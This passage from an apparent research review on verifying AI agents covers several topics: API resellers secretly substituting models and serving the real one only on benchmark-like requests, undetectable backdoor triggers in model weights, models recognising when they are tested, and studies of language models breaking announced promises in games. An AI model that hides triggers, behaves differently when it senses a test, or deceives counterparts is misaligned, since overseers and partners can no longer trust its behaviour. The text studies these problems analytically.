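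*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai et al., 2025) studies this tactic and several others that make substitution hard to detect, including compressing the model, limiting the information customers receive, and serving the right model whenever a request looks like a benchmark. If the provider recognises every test, a cheat passes 95% of the time, just as an honest provider does, so the test can't distinguish them. Otherwise, such tests are another case of two-sided noise, in which an honest provider sometimes fails and a cheat sometimes passes.

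*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied Gao, Liang and Guestrin's test to three services that resell access to well-known models, covering eight model configurations and four benchmarks. One service's answers, sold as GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini, differed significantly from official ones on two benchmarks. Testing every configuration on every benchmark would produce one or two false alarms even if all the services were honest, but a separate fingerprinting method also indicated a mismatch in these two cases. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

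*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) uses 16 models from ten families to study full substitution and to estimate what share of requests a service sends to another model. That share is useful to a customer who buys thousands of answers. But Column cares about one act, and a service that runs the claimed model 99% of the time can still switch models for that act.

### Why the weights don't settle the act

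Even if Column knows exactly which model will act, he may not know how it will act. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can hide a trigger in it that no feasible test will find. They also proved that, for certain kinds of model, even full access to the weights doesn't make the trigger detectable.

If a model cooperates in 1,000 tests drawn at random from the situations it will face, Column can be 95% confident that it defects in fewer than 0.3% of those situations. But, as with black-box tests of other programs, he can't rely on this result if the model can tell a test from the real interaction. In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that the model told testers it thought they were testing it.

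Attestation can make test results more credible, though not more complete. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes earlier work on using trusted hardware to certify a model's scores on measures of performance, fairness or safety. Such a certificate shows that Row didn't invent the score, but Column still has to judge whether the test resembles the real interaction.

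He can avoid that judgement if he knows the exact input in advance. With the weights, a noise-free system and an agreed seed, he can run the model on the real prompt and see what it will do, whether or not it would recognise a test. If someone picks the seed later, he learns only the odds, and in Kovařík and colleagues' game that was enough to destroy trust. If the model will first search the web, call a tool or read a message from its owner, he can't run the real input because it doesn't exist yet.

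### When an agent gives its word

Most agents announce what they will do without offering proof. Economists call such an announcement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it and isn't bound by it.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine language models in six one-off games. They told each model what it and the others had publicly announced, then asked for its real action. The models broke their promises in 56.6% of cases. Rates ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 56.6% and GPT-5 at 63.9%. The frequency of each kind of breach depended on who would benefit.

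| Effect of breaking the promise, if the others keep theirs | How often models did so when they could |
|---|---|
| Helps the agent without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the agent and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the agent | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

These figures are probably weak evidence of how models treat promises they make themselves, because the researchers chose the announcements, told the models to maximise their payoffs and attached no penalty to breaking a promise. The models still kept promises more often than a purely selfish player, who would break one whenever that was profitable. Most of the models' explanations didn't mention breaking a promise, which Shi and colleagues interpret as unreflective pursuit of payoffs. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have noticed the conflict without mentioning it.

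In a later experiment, reported in *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds. In each round, every agent made a private plan, announced an action and then acted.

| Model | Announcements broken in one game | Announcements broken in another |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
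| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

Incentives explain part of the pattern. In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. If the others all keep a promise to make the greatest effort, an agent gets 5 by doing the same and 4 by doing slightly less, using the earlier paper's payoffs. In the Diner's Dilemma, five people split a bill equally, and a diner who promised to order the cheap dish gains 3.8 by ordering the expensive one. If all five order the expensive dish, each gets 2 instead of 3, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

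A high rate of broken promises isn't always harmful. GPT-5.2's agents mostly announced the cheap dish, ordered the expensive one and got a payoff of 2 each. Llama's agents broke their word just as often in the same game, but they announced the expensive dish and ordered the cheap one, which gave them 2.99. The rate also doesn't show how informative the announcements are. If an agent always did the opposite of what it announced, the others could predict its order perfectly. They would learn nothing from an agent that announced the cheap dish whatever it planned to order.

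Some models became more honest with experience. In the Diner's Dilemma, Claude Opus 4.6 broke all of its announcements in the first round, 6% in the second and between 12% and 28% after that. Agents could see everyone's past announcements and actions, which may have given them a reason to keep their word. GPT-5.2 did not become more honest in that game. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches were already in the agent's private plan.

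Mixing models caused a further problem, because some treated announcements as binding and others treated them as cheap talk. This led to differences in payoffs that appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten. A model that treats announcements as binding may do well among copies of itself and badly among other models, so results from groups of identical agents are a poor guide to mixed groups.

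The same model can also be inconsistent within one kind of game. *From Apology to Action* (2026) reproduces messages between agents in games where they could apologise and propose cooperation. In one trial, Gemini said it would cooperate and did. In another, Claude proposed cooperating and then defected against a partner who cooperated. In a third, Claude described mutual defection as cooperation, which suggests that an agent may break a promise because it has misunderstood the game. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common each outcome is.

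An agent may also promise something it can't do. A chatbot might promise to send a reminder tomorrow even though it has no way to start a conversation. *Empty Commitments* (2026) distinguishes such promises, which are defective when made, from feasible ones that the agent later breaks. If Column can see the agent's tools and memory, he can check for impossible promises without predicting its behaviour.

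Even a sincere and feasible promise isn't a commitment if someone else can get it cancelled. In the simulated workplace chats of *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026), larger models and those that reason before answering dropped a promise when anyone told them to, even someone who hadn't received it. Smaller models made the opposite mistake and kept a promise after the recipient had released them from it. Nearly all the models also obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise.

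Telling the models who may release a promise corrected their excessive deference, but to ignore a bystander's attempt to revive a promise, they also needed a record of which promises were still in force. The paper suggests that an agent could keep this record itself. Before relying on it, a counterpart would have to check that the agent consults the record and that the agent's owner can't edit it. An attested program could help show both.
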